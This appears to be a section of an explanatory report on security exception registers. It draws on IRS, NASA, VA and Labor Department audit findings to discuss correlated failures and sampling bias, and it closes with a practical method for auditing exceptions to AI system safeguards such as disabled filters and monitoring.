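If 100 exceptions each carry a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure and fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 63%. With 300 exceptions, it is 95%. In practice, exceptions often share a cause of failure. For example, 100 teams may have switched off a filter and all be relying on the same monitor instead. The table shows how shared causes change the result. In each row, every exception has about a 1% yearly chance of failing, so on average about one fails per year.

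| Source of the risk | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 100 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Each exception has its own cause | 63% | Almost zero |
| Half from its own cause, half from the shared monitor | 40% | 0.5% |
| Only the shared monitor | 1% | 1% |

When failures share a cause, a year without any is more likely, but the bad years are much worse. A company can suspend one misused account in an afternoon. If a monitor shared by 100 systems fails, they all lose their protection on the same day, and the few people who know how to investigate have to choose which to look at first. By then, the company will probably have had many years without a failure, which made the arrangement look safe.

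Exceptions can also make one another more dangerous. On the IRS platform with 27 accepted gaps, the lack of secure communications could have let an attacker steal a password. The platform could not reliably tell users apart, so investigators might not have known whose account the attacker had used. It also could not detect unauthorized changes to software, so any the attacker made could have stayed in place. TIGTA did not report such an attack, but an official who considered the three gaps separately would have underestimated the risk of accepting them together.

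The shuttle program had a similar problem. From 2001, it no longer required Boeing, which analyzed its hazards, to consider how they could combine across the whole shuttle. Boeing then studied each subsystem separately. No person or office in the program's management was responsible for an overall picture of the risk, so nobody was in a good position to judge the combined risk of 3,233 waivers.

### Do auditors find trouble because they look for it?

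Auditors rarely choose what to examine at random. TIGTA used judgment to select the 401 repair plans, and it explains in its 2024 report that the results of such a sample do not apply to the whole population. The 73% rate of late reviews therefore applies only to those 401 plans. Across all 12,089 plans, the sample establishes only that staff reviewed at least 291 late, which would be 2.4% if every other review had been on time.

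Investigations after accidents are even more biased. The Columbia investigators counted NASA's waivers because a shuttle had broken up. Nobody appoints a similar board for a program without an accident, so it is hard to know how many safe programs also have a thousand unreviewed waivers. The shuttle's record shows that old waivers can accumulate under a demanding safety process, but not how much they raise the chance of a disaster.

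Organizations under audit often say that auditors overlook the measures they took in place of the required ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) rejected all 19 recommendations in VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), arguing that many of the changes were already under way or complete and that its compensating controls dealt with the risks. The auditors replied that some of those controls did not exist during the audited year and that others did not address the particular risk. For example, VA cited its standards for setting up computers securely, but those standards do not stop staff from changing the settings later.

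Seventeen of the 19 recommendations repeated or modified earlier ones, which could mean that VA is slow to improve or that its auditors are hard to satisfy. But auditors evidently do report good results. VA's auditors closed six older recommendations, including two about tracking repair plans, because they no longer found the problems. TIGTA's 2024 auditors deliberately chose higher-risk repairs and still found that 16 of the 20 had worked. They could not test two others.

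The IRS software count mostly avoids the sampling problem because it covers all 939 items on the list. It is strong evidence about outdated software at one agency in one month, but it provides little evidence about exceptions elsewhere. KPMG's finding about departed owners is much less precise. Even if KPMG had picked the 15 systems at random, two departed owners would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 40%.

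Audits can also miss problems. In one of KPMG's tests, the Labor Department could not provide user lists and access forms for 12 of the 87 systems, so KPMG could not tell whether the access controls on those systems worked. An unrecorded exception is even harder to find, because it will never appear in a sample drawn from the register.

### How to test an AI exception register

An auditor should therefore begin with the live settings and then look for matching entries in the register. For an AI system, the settings show which accounts have a filter or monitoring turned off, who belongs to groups with relaxed access, and which coding agents can act without approval. The auditor should export the settings directly, because a list prepared by the product team may leave out the same exceptions as the register.

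Suppose a company's register lists 80 exceptions, 20 of them past their end date. Someone who reads only the register would conclude that a quarter are overdue. The auditor's export shows 100 places where a safeguard is off. Of these, 65 match an entry in the register, including all 20 overdue ones, and 35 have no entry. So 55 of the 100 relaxed safeguards have no valid permission, and the register's other 15 entries describe safeguards that are already back on.

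| Test | How to run it | Result that needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entries | Look for an entry for every relaxed setting | A safeguard is off and no entry explains it |
| Dead entries | Look for a relaxed setting for every entry | The safeguard is back on, or the system no longer exists |
| End dates | Compare each end date with the log of when the safeguard returned | It returned late or not at all |
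| Owners | Find each owner in the staff directory and ask about the risk | The owner has left or does not know about the exception |
| Reasons | Ask an engineer from another team to explain the exception from its entry | The engineer cannot tell why anyone still needs it |
| Renewals | Compare each renewal with the previous request | The wording is the same and there are no new test results |
| Compensating controls | Send test requests that the control should catch | It catches fewer than the entry promised |
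| Combinations | Group entries by account, model and monitor | One account has several exceptions, or one monitor supports many |
| Exempt systems | Check a sample of systems that staff have labeled as outside the rules | The label is wrong or out of date |

Auditors often skip systems labeled as exempt from a rule, because those systems need no exception to it. KPMG found seven systems at the Bureau of Labor Statistics with a label that wrongly kept them out of the Labor Department's security reporting. The labels dated from an older policy that had a category for "minor" systems. The department had since dropped the category, but the labels remained. Similarly, an AI model that staff labeled as an internal experiment could start serving customers without anyone changing its label.

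The settings can also be misleading, because a control panel may show that a filter is on while a software fault sends some requests around it. To check, the auditor should send a few requests that the filter ought to block, through the same route that customers use. A customer that cannot see its AI provider's internal settings can also run this test if the provider's terms allow it.

Auditors can use usage logs to find exceptions that nobody needs. If a team has an exception for malware analysis but has not used it in 90 days, the auditor can ask the team to give it up. The team may object that it needs the exception for emergencies, which could be true of an incident response team. In that case, the company could keep the exception switched off and let a senior person turn it on during an incident.

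An auditor needs a random sample to estimate how common a defect is. If 59 randomly chosen entries from a large register all have a current owner, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of entries lack one. The auditor should also examine the exceptions that look most dangerous, but report those results separately, because mixing the two samples would make the register look worse than it is. The report should also give the number of days each safeguard stayed off past its exception's end date, since a filter restored one day late is a much smaller problem than one that has been off for three years.

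The auditor should repeat the export after the company says it has fixed the problems. The IRS closed its finding about outdated software with a set of policies and a website, and two and a half years passed before anyone reported that 936 of 939 items still had no recorded decision.
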